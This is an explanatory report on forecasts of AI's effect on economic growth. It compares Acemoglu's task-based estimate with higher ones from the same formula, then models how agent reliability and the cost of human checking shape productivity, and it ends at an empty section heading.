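# Economic growth scenarios for narrow, agentic and general AI, and why forecasts for general AI are so uncertain

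## What economists mean by narrow, agentic and general AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise economic growth by doing work more cheaply than people do and by helping people find new technologies. Economists usually express the effect as percentage points added to the yearly growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of forecasts published since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 at about 0.1 to about 30 points. By comparison, average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years.

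Most of the forecasts fall at the low end of that range. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists fourteen, and twelve of them run from 0.07 points a year, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, to 2.8. The other two are 18, from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30, from *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI. Both high figures are total growth rates, so the growth they add is two or three points less. Most of the gap between the low and high forecasts comes from the kind of AI each economist had in mind. The low forecasts are mostly estimates of how far tools like today's will spread in about a decade, while the two high ones are based on AI advancing until it can do all work, or nearly all.

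### Three kinds of AI

Narrow AI, sometimes called tool AI, performs or helps with particular tasks while people run the work as a whole. Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of steps to a finished result with little human involvement. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) can perform every task that people can. In an insurance office, narrow AI would summarise a claim for the clerk who handles it, while an agentic system would handle the claim from the first email to the payment. General AI could also manage the office and, with a robot body, inspect a flooded basement.

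Economists also use the term "transformative AI" for any AI, whatever its design, whose economic effects are at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

Few economists use all three of the labels narrow, agentic and general, and those who share a label often mean different things by it. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, has only two categories, tools and agents. Its agents do every task at least as well as people and can copy themselves, so its results for agents apply to AGI, not to the agentic products now on sale. The OECD reviewed existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). Its article on the findings, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that break down tasks and work over long periods with minimal supervision, though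 the number of agents doing a job hardly matters for growth.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, uses a weaker definition of AGI as the ability to perform all *cognitive* tasks at least as well as skilled humans. By that standard, an AI that cannot fix a roof may still count as general.

Economists can't put these labels into an equation, so they represent AI with quantities they can measure. The easiest is the share of tasks that AI affects. It is harder to capture whether a person must step in between tasks to check the output and pass it on. That is most of the difference between narrow and agentic AI, and standard models handle it badly because they treat each task separately. Economists can include agents in such a model only indirectly, by assuming that AI covers more tasks or saves more on each. This is probably one reason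 why there are few growth forecasts specifically for agentic AI.

In economic models, general AI differs from narrow and agentic AI because it leaves no necessary task that only people can do. As long as any such task remains, the supply of people limits output. Without that limit, machines can build more machines, and output can grow as fast as the machines multiply. Trammell and Korinek set their threshold for transformative AI at the point where capital (machines, buildings, software) substitutes for labour closely enough to drive growth by itself. An AI that does all office work but no physical work might not cross that threshold.

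The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) comes closest to a single scale covering narrow, agentic and general AI. It grades future AI by whether it beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or beats experts at virtually all of them. The middle grade has two versions, one with humans "in the loop" for most tasks and one with humans out of the loop.

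### How a task-based model works

Most of the models behind these forecasts are based on the task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses contract review as an example. Suppose a lawyer earns $100 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour, so each review costs $50. The lawyer keeps the task if software does it for $60, but the firm switches once better software brings the price down to $5. AI progress is a long series of such switches, each of which lowers costs and frees workers for the remaining tasks.

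For small changes economists can use a shortcut, Hulten's theorem, and multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the saving there; Acemoglu's estimate rests on it. For large changes they need to know how the tasks combine. Korinek and colleagues use the standard formula

$$Y=\Big(\sum_i \omega_i^{1/\sigma}\,y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\Big)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $Y$ is total output, $y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, and $\omega_i$ is the share of spending that goes to it at the start. The important symbol is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

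Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, and AI multiplies the output of one by a thousand while the output of the other stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them, $\sigma$, is 2, total output rises 266-fold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, total output almost doubles, and further progress on the automated task alone can never raise it past double. When $\sigma$ is below one, every task is necessary, and the task that has not improved is a weak link, or bottleneck. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

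Korinek and colleagues set $\sigma$ at 0.5. The evidence for that value is thin given its importance. The value traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and other published estimates range from below one to above one.

Automation in such a model also makes the remaining human work more valuable, at least for a while. Trammell and Korinek explain that each time the share of tasks that only people can do halves, the same workforce can put twice as much labor into each remaining task. If there is enough capital to perform the automated tasks, total output rises, and an extra worker adds more to it than before. The effect ends once there are no tasks left that only people can do.

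### Productivity and the supply of ideas

Many of the forecasts are for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 percent, hours worked by 1 percent and the capital stock by 3 percent. If workers receive 60 percent of national income and owners of capital receive 40 percent, economists attribute 0.6 percentage points of the growth to labour (60 percent of 1) and 1.2 points to capital (40 percent of 3). The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth, which economists usually interpret as better technology and organisation.

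A forecast of AI's effect on TFP is lower than a forecast of the same AI's effect on output per worker, because firms respond to better technology by investing in more capital. Cunningham's list gives one set of OECD projections for the United States both as 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year and as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Forecasts therefore differ partly because they use different measures, but this accounts for only a small part of a thirty-point gap.

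In the long run, TFP depends on new ideas. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, explained why in a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025). An employer needs a million computers to make a million workers more productive with them, but all the workers can use the same new idea at once. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for new ones.

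It also depends on how hard the next idea is to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, and found that keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Economists call growth under these conditions semi-endogenous. Trammell and Korinek write it as

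$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology, $A$ is its current level and $L$ is the number of researchers. A positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and $\lambda$ below one means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the progress. $g_A$ stays constant only if growth in $L$ raises it exactly as much as growth in $A$ lowers it. This gives $g_A = g_L\,\lambda/\beta$, where $g_L$ is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If that number stops growing, technological growth falls towards zero.

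Trammell and Korinek take a value of about one third for $\lambda/\beta$ from Bloom and colleagues. At that value, the number of researchers must grow by 3 percent a year to sustain technological growth of 1 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek also report a higher estimate of three fifths by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that head counts overstate the growth in research effort because the average researcher has become less able as the profession has expanded.

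Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, go further and dispute the premise. They find that patents per unit of research input are rising on average, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has held fairly steady. The growth that firms achieve apart from their patents has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, so this evidence probably does not settle the matter. If Fort and colleagues are right, extra research effort would produce more growth than the older estimates imply.

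In this argument, AI affects growth through $L$. Human researchers take decades to train and come from a slowly growing population, whereas AI researchers could be added by running more copies in data centres. Sytsma notes that AI that can do research tasks could raise the effective number of researchers far above the human workforce, and much of the case for very fast growth depends on that possibility.

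### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in the size of the economy, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in how fast it grows. In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years. The table compares a gain of that size with one extra percentage point of growth every year for thirty years. In both cases the economy starts at 100 and would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

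| Year | Without AI | 7 percent gain over ten years | One extra point a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 130 | 134 |
| 20 | 149 | 159 | 181 |
| 30 | 181 | 194 | 243 |

During the first decade, growth is 2.7 percent a year on the level-effect path and 3 percent on the growth-effect path, and the two would still be hard to tell apart in year eight. Then the level effect runs out and growth on that path drops back to 2 percent. By year 30, the level effect has made the economy 7 percent larger than it would have been, and the growth effect has made it 34 percent larger.

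Cheaper software is a simple case of a level effect. As Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out, software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so even a price of zero would bring only a limited boost, and the price could fall no further after that. In a broader example from the consultancy Oxford Economics, a scenario with fast adoption of AI lifts average world growth in the 2030s to almost 3 percent a year, against 2.4 percent in its baseline, and the lift fades as adoption approaches saturation.

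Some forecasts include both effects. A 2023 projection by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarised by Cunningham, combines an 18 percent productivity gain over ten years with a permanent extra percentage point of growth. Output nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of a third in their baseline.

Ten-year totals and yearly rates are easy to confuse. AI Frontiers reports a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71 percent and Korinek's 18 percent, but the first is a ten-year total and the second is a yearly rate. Per year, the difference is about 250-fold.

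More research does not automatically bring a growth effect either. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a one-time increase in research input raises the long-run level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate. A lasting acceleration would require research effort to keep growing faster.

Electricity, antibiotics and computers did not move US growth away from 2 percent for long, which is some reason to expect level effects from AI. Jones's explanation is that ideas kept getting harder to find, so growth would have slowed without these inventions. AI might be the next such invention. If so, it could contribute a lot even if measured growth stayed at 2 percent, because growth would have been slower without it, though nobody could observe that slower path. Jones still expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years.

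### Scenarios and forecasts

Most of the work on general AI consists of scenarios, which work out what would happen if certain assumptions held, rather than forecasts, which are claims about what will happen. The organisers of a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research conference asked contributors to suspend disbelief and assume that transformative AI exists (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*). Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, nor do Trammell and Korinek. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside its scope.

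A person can therefore believe that AI could cause very fast growth and still forecast little change. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists thought exceptionally rapid AI progress could bring major increases in GDP growth, but they gave such progress a 14 percent chance and expected growth to stay close to its historical trend.

*GATE* produces growth of 30 percent a year under its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not personally predict such growth in the United States over the next ten years. He expects it to take longer and allows that the model may be wrong. General AI might not arrive on schedule, and even if it does arrive, the economy might not respond as the equations imply.

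Averaging over the possibilities is of limited help. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of 16 extra points of growth, and otherwise expects half a point, would report an average of about two points, which they don't expect in either case.

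## Acemoglu's estimate for task-level AI, and higher estimates from the same formula

Daron Acemoglu's forecast is the lowest of the well-known ones. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates that narrow AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Other economists have put their own numbers into the same formula, or a similar one, and some of their estimates are at least ten times higher. The formula has only four inputs, so it is fairly easy to see where they disagree.

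### Hulten's theorem

Suppose firms produce one unit of output at a cost $C$ by carrying out many tasks, and $s_i$ is the share of that cost that goes to task $i$. If AI lowers the cost of task $i$ by a small fraction $\pi_i$, the cost of a unit of output falls by about

$$-\frac{\Delta C}{C}\approx\sum_i s_i\,\pi_i$$

For example, if a firm spends 5 percent of its budget on translation and translation becomes 10 percent cheaper, its total costs fall by 0.5 percent. The firm will also rearrange its work to use more translation, but for a small price change this adds almost nothing to the savings. The firm was already using the cheapest mix of inputs it could find, and slightly different mixes cost nearly the same.

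When costs fall by 0.5 percent across a whole economy, the same labour and capital can produce about 0.5 percent more, which is a rise in TFP. For tasks that AI does not affect, $\pi_i$ is zero, so the sum reduces to

$$\text{TFP gain}\approx\text{share of the economy's tasks affected}\times\text{average cost saving on them}$$

This is Hulten's theorem. It assumes competitive markets, in which the amount spent on a task measures how much the task matters to output.

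### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu calculates the share of tasks affected by multiplying the share that AI could do by the fraction of those tasks where using it is profitable. He calculates the cost saving by multiplying the saving on labour by labour's share of the cost.

Acemoglu identifies the tasks that AI could do using ratings by a team led by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI. The team went through O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, and sorted the tasks by how much of each one AI could complete well: none, less than half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. He counts only tasks in the top two groups, which make up 19.9 percent of the economy when weighted by wages.

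Acemoglu takes the share of exposed tasks where AI is worth adopting from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. They estimated that at current costs US firms would find it worth adopting for 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies that figure to every kind of exposed task and keeps it fixed for ten years. Multiplying 19.9 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of the economy.

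Acemoglu puts the saving on labour at 27 percent, the average of the gains in two trials. Noy and Zhang found a gain of 40 percent when professionals used ChatGPT for writing, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gain of 14 percent when customer service workers used an AI assistant. He left out a trial by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, because its single programming task was too narrowly defined. Treating such gains as cost savings slightly overstates the savings, since a worker who handles 14 percent more chats an hour costs only 12 percent less per chat.

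Labour is also only part of what a task costs, and the rest pays for computers, offices and other capital. In his first draft, from 2024, Acemoglu put labour's share of the cost at 0.57. His published result implies about 0.53, which brings the saving on a whole task down to about 14 percent. The full calculation is

$$0.199\times0.23\times0.27\times0.53\approx0.0066$$

With 0.57 as the last input, the formula gives 0.7 percent, the figure in the first draft. Tyler Cowen wrote in a blog post on the draft, Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that he would find 0.71 points a *year* plausible.

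Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the trials tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Resetting a customer's password is easy, since there are few ways to do it and everyone can see whether it worked. Deciding whether a struggling firm should get a loan is hard, because the right answer depends on the circumstances and nobody finds out for years whether the decision was good. AI has little to learn from on hard tasks, and people must spend time checking its work. After allowing for them, Acemoglu lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent. The estimate would fall by about that much if, for example, a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them as on easy ones.

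Acemoglu converts the TFP gain into a GDP gain by allowing for the investment that higher productivity attracts. If firms keep investing until capital earns the same return as before, GDP rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of national income, which is about 60 percent. A TFP gain of 0.66 percent therefore raises GDP by about 1.1 percent over ten years. An investment boom beyond this would raise GDP further, though part of the extra output would pay for the machines.

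### Other economists' inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula and reassessed the evidence for each input. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, did the same for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, and added a timetable for adoption. At the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) made a similar calculation industry by industry in *Miracle or Myth?*. In 2023, Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* used a different method and estimated 1.5 percentage points a year of extra labour productivity growth. For Goldman Sachs, the table gives the inputs that would produce roughly the same result in Acemoglu's formula.

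| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Part where firms use AI | Saving on labour | Labour share | TFP gain over ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.53 | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, phased in | 25%, rising to 40% | applied | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, low adoption | varies by industry | 23% | 30% | not applied | about 2.5% | 0.25 |
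| Filippucci and colleagues, high adoption | varies by industry, wider | 40% | 30% | not applied | about 6% | 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Goldman Sachs, reconstructed | 25% | 100% | 63% | 0.57 | about 9% | about 0.9 |

Aghion and Bunel's result is almost ten times Acemoglu's first-draft figure because they use higher values for three inputs that are multiplied together. Their share of tasks exposed to AI is 3 times his, their share of those tasks where using AI is profitable is 2.2 times his, and their cost saving is 1.5 times his. The evidence is stronger for some of these changes than for others.

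The change in exposure has the largest effect and, in my reading of the numbers, would be the easiest to dispute.

The higher figure comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require, whereas Eloundou's team rated the tasks themselves. The threefold rise therefore reflects a different measure more than new evidence about what AI can do. The case for raising the 23 percent is stronger. Keeping it fixed assumes that AI gets no cheaper in ten years, but Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs have been falling by 22 percent a year. At that pace, Svanberg's method gives about 50 percent after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would give 80 percent.

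The saving is higher because it includes the programming trial and uses later results for the customer service workers, whose gain had grown to about 25 percent after a few months. The formula gives 0.07 points a year with the lowest published value for every input, and 1.24 with the highest.

Arnon differs from Acemoglu mainly in how he reads the Eloundou ratings. Eloundou's team also gave its five groups scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu took the middle score to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task, and he excluded that group because he counts only tasks where AI can do more than half. The team originally defined the group as 50 to 90 percent, so Arnon includes it with a weight of 70 percent. He also gives the next group a weight of 95 percent, compared with Acemoglu's 75. These choices double the exposed share of the economy from 20 to 40 percent.

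Arnon projects that the gains from AI will arrive unevenly. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The boost then fades as firms run out of new places to use AI. TFP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. This is mostly a rise in the level of TFP rather than in its long-run growth rate. Growth does stay 0.04 percentage points a year higher, because the industries that use AI most were already growing faster and come to make up more of the economy.

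Acemoglu multiplies by a labour share of 0.53, but the OECD economists leave this step out. They reason that a programmer who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and a desk, so saving time saves capital as well as labour. This choice alone makes the result almost 1.9 times as large. It seems reasonable for office equipment, but less so for capital that a firm needs however fast its staff work.

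They also use the share of firms that will adopt AI instead of estimating where AI is profitable. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025), in slides on *Miracle or Myth?*, set that share at 23 percent after ten years if AI spreads like electricity, and at 40 percent if it spreads like computers and the internet. The high-adoption case also assumes that companies build more software around the language models, which lets AI help with more tasks. Savings then pass between industries. For example, cheaper accounting lowers costs for every firm that buys it.

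The OECD estimates have since gone up. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. The industries most open to AI, such as finance and professional services, make up about a quarter of the US economy and around 15 percent of the Italian and Japanese economies. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) puts the gain in US TFP at up to 0.9 percentage points a year.

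Trade spreads some of these gains between countries. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) projects that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person across the OECD and G20 countries. Countries that adopt AI slowly can still buy cheaper imports from faster adopters, but their own exporters become less competitive.

Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points refer to labour productivity, and correspond to about 0.9 points of TFP. Its economists estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of labour tasks in advanced economies. For Acemoglu's formula to give 0.9 points, firms would have to use AI for all of those tasks and save 63 percent of the labour cost. A saving that large is possible where AI replaces workers altogether, and Goldman Sachs (2023) counted the output of displaced workers in their new jobs as well as the higher productivity of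 those who stayed. Full adoption within ten years is less plausible. The 1.5 points were for the ten years after widespread adoption, whenever that happened. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, by the same economists, put dates on the effect and expected it to reach 0.4 points of US growth by 2034.

Different assumptions about the saving per task can also be enough to produce very different growth estimates. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of the AI company Anthropic. The exposed share and the labour share nearly match, and the whole difference between the estimates comes from how much time AI saves on each task.

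Aghion and Bunel compared their estimate with the effects of two earlier technologies. Electricity raised labour productivity growth in Europe by 1.3 percentage points a year in the 1920s, and digital technology raised it in the United States by 0.8 points between 1996 and 2007. Their estimate of 0.68 points of TFP growth falls between the two, at roughly 1.1 points when converted to labour productivity growth. The comparison assumes that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and computers, so it isn't evidence that AI does.

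### How far the formula can stretch

The theorem works well for changes as small as Acemoglu's. If 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks become 14.4 percent cheaper, the theorem gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent. The full task-based model gives 0.69 percent when the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 0.77 percent when it is 2. Any serious objection to Acemoglu's result therefore has to be about his inputs or what he leaves out.

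Hulten's formula fails for large changes, which makes it unsuitable for general AI. Suppose AI made half of all tasks 90 percent cheaper. Productivity would rise 2.3-fold with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and 5.5-fold with $\sigma$ at 2, but the formula gives the same estimate in both cases because it does not include $\sigma$.

The spending shares also change as costs fall. Between 1995 and 2007, productivity in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800 percent, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent, so each further improvement applied to a smaller part of the economy. Economists call the resulting drag on growth Baumol's growth disease, after William Baumol, and the OECD team use a model of many industries to allow for it. The drag is worst when AI helps only a few industries and customers do not want much more of what those industries sell. A law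 firm may draft contracts twice as fast, for example, but its clients may not need twice as many. If AI also improved robots, the gains would reach farms and building sites, and the drag would be smaller.

### What the estimate leaves out

According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Acemoglu divides AI's possible effects on productivity into four channels. His estimate covers two of them: AI taking over more tasks, and AI helping people with the tasks they keep. It leaves out improvements in work that machines already do, as well as new tasks and products. Arnon's projections also leave out new tasks and products, and he adds that they ignore changes in quality, which could improve or worsen. Acemoglu doubts that everything new would be beneficial, because some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, could add to GDP while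 making people worse off.

Faster science is a more serious omission, because new ideas can keep raising productivity after every firm has adopted AI. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. They caution that the gains from faster science may take time, because AI has proposed millions of possible new materials that people still have to test in laboratories. Weak competition could instead make the gains from AI smaller than estimated, since a few large firms control much of the data and computing power that AI needs.

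Acemoglu defends these omissions by pointing to his ten-year horizon. He accepts that AI could transform scientific discovery, but does not expect advances large enough to matter for the whole economy in that time. The history of electricity gives him some support. Factories gained little from it for about thirty years, until small electric motors let them drop the central drive shaft and rearrange their machines.

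The ten-year horizon is a weaker reason to leave out progress in AI itself, which can be large over that time. Jones and Tonetti, in a study of past automation, point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If the machine's costs fell by 22 percent a year, the task would cost 92 percent less after ten years. Acemoglu's 27 percent saving comes from trials of early tools and doesn't account for any such decline.

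Even if AI did its tasks for free, Hulten's formula would give a gain of at most 4.6 percent over ten years, or just under half a point a year, if AI reached only 4.6 percent of the economy. Much larger effects require AI to do many more tasks, and Acemoglu seems to agree that this matters most. In The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), he said AI would have to automate 40 percent of a typical worker's tasks for him to reconsider. With his figures for the cost saving and the labour share, automating 40 percent of tasks would raise TFP by 5.7 percent over ten years, close to the high OECD estimate.

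### Which of the 2024 inputs are out of date

The exposure ratings are the most outdated part of the estimate. Eloundou's team rated what the language models of 2023 could do, alone or with extra software. Acemoglu relied on the same view of the technology when he argued in Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024) that doctors would need much more reliable models before AI could help them with diagnosis. AI agents can now do a far wider range of work, which ratings of a chatbot on single tasks do not capture.

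The 23 percent is also out of date, since it described the costs of one kind of AI at one moment. The share of workers who use AI is not a substitute, because the formula requires the share of exposed tasks for which firms use AI. A survey by Bick and colleagues found that 26 percent of US workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024, but someone who drafts one email a week with ChatGPT counts as a user. Official surveys that asked about regular use in a firm's main business found adoption of only 5 to 15 percent at around the same time.

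Later trials have changed the estimated saving on labour less than one might expect. In the *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief review seven studies with an average gain of 37 percent, ten points above Acemoglu's figure. Arnon's average, from an overlapping set of studies, is about 25 percent. One of his sources is a larger trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which developers completed 26 percent more tasks, so Acemoglu was probably right to leave out the narrow programming trial, where the gain was more than twice as large.

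Raising only the labour saving per task, from 27 to 37 percent, increases Acemoglu's result to 0.9 percent over ten years, which is still less than 0.1 percentage points a year. If 40 percent of tasks are also exposed to AI, and using it is profitable for half of them, the gain becomes 3.9 percent, or about 0.4 points a year. That is six times his estimate, with the labour saving on each task still at 37 percent.

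Acemoglu lowered his own estimates between the first draft and the published paper, from 0.71 to 0.66 percent for the main estimate and from 0.55 to 0.53 percent for the one that allows for hard tasks. Some official forecasts remain close to his. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, projected that AI would add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*.

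Most of the trials behind these numbers tested people working with an AI assistant. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, Alex Imas writes that agents such as Claude Code seem able to automate a huge range of tasks, but that it is too early to see their effect in the data.

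## Software agents and the step from single tasks to finished work

Acemoglu's formula adds up savings on separate tasks. An agent does a series of tasks in a row, so the saving also depends on how often a person has to step in. Software developers adopted agents earlier than most other workers, and economists have measured how much more code these developers write and how many more programs they finish.

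### One check at the end

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) describe production as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. A firm can also let AI do several steps in a row and have the worker check only the last step's output, which they call a chain. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, collects data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI handles the three middle steps as a chain, the data scientist checks only the draft report.

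A long chain needs no more checking than a short one, but it is more likely to fail. If AI gets step $i$ right with probability $q_i$, and mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of these probabilities. The worker reruns the chain until the result is right, so the expected time is

$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell\,q_{\ell+1}\cdots q_r}$$

where $\ell$ is the first step, $r$ is the last, and $t_r$ is the time it takes to instruct the AI and check the last step once.

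In an invented example, a ten-step job takes a person 100 minutes. If AI does the steps and the person checks each one, the job takes 40 minutes. If an agent does all ten steps and the person checks once at the end, it takes 15 minutes. But when the agent's run fails, the person redoes the whole job by hand, which takes another 100 minutes.

| Reliability per step | Chance that all ten steps succeed | Expected minutes with the agent |
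|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 80 |
| 95% | 60% | 55 |
| 97.2% | 75% | 40 |
| 99% | 90% | 25 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 16 |

Below 97.2 percent, the firm does better by checking every step. An improvement from 90 to 95 percent halves the error rate, but the firm still spends 40 minutes on the job. The next few percentage points cut the time to 25 minutes. Demirer, Horton and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where better AI may do little for a firm until it becomes worthwhile to rearrange the whole workflow. Firms would probably reach that point at different times, so national statistics might still show a fairly smooth rise.

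Current agents often succeed too rarely to be worth using. In the example, the agent must complete the whole run successfully at least 75 percent of the time. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the leading agents succeeded in less than two thirds of their attempts on ShellBench, a test of personal chores such as handling emails, calendars and bills.

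Rerunning a failed job may take less time than redoing it by hand. At 95 percent reliability, the formula above gives an average of 25 minutes instead of 55. This assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but an agent that misunderstood its instructions once may well do so again. Automatic tests are a safer remedy. If tests catch four out of five errors along the way and the agent fixes them, reliability per step rises from 95 to 99 percent.

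A chain can even make it worthwhile to give AI a step that it does badly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues give an example with three steps, measured here in minutes:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI's work | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm decided on each step separately, it would use AI only for the third, and the job would take 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the worker checks only the last, the average time falls to 15.6 minutes. About three quarters of the runs fail, but each run takes only four minutes to check, and the worker no longer spends 25 minutes on the first step.

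The saving depends on the worker noticing every failure. If the worker missed one in ten faulty results, more than a fifth of the accepted work would be wrong, because so many of the results are faulty.

The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does well are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the job takes about 24 minutes. Half the tasks are exposed to AI in both cases, so a formula like Acemoglu's would give the same saving for both.

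Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested these predictions by combining the Eloundou ratings with Anthropic's data on the tasks people give to its AI model, Claude. They took the order of the steps from a handbook of business processes and, for a wider range of jobs, from a language model. They found that AI tends to do consecutive steps. Of two similar steps, AI is more likely to do the one whose neighbouring steps it also does, and it does less of the work in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered. These findings fit the theory, though neighbouring steps may also resemble each other in ways that the ratings don't capture.

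Chains can also remove hand-overs between workers. If one employee collects data and another analyses it, the first must pass on the files and explain them. One worker with an agent could do both jobs and would need less skill in each than before. The model does not predict whether jobs will become broader, since AI may also make the remaining hand-overs easier.

### Human checking as the scarce input

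In the invented example, a perfect agent would still leave 15 minutes of human work per job. Checking would then limit the worker to 6.7 times as many jobs as by hand, however cheap the agent became.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this argument to the whole economy. They expect the cost of doing a job with AI to keep falling as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result to fall much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience. Agents will therefore be able to do more and more work that nobody can afford to check, and the capacity to check will limit growth. They note that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds.

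Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work themselves, so firms that automate junior jobs stop training the experts they will need later. Today's experts are also helping to train their replacements by turning their knowledge into data for AI.

A firm can still use an agent's work without checking it. The firm keeps the savings, while other people bear some of the harm from the mistakes. If many firms did this, measured output could grow very fast while much of it failed to do what people wanted, a result that Catalini and colleagues call a "Hollow Economy". A GDP growth forecast could then come true without people becoming much better off.

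One objection is that AI can check the work of other AI. Catalini and colleagues reply that the checking system may have the same blind spots as the one that did the work. That is plausible for two copies of the same model, but less so for a calculator, a software test or a mathematical proof. Firms can also check a sample instead of everything, as factories do. How scarce checking becomes therefore depends on how much of it needs a person, which their argument does not establish.

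### From code to finished programs

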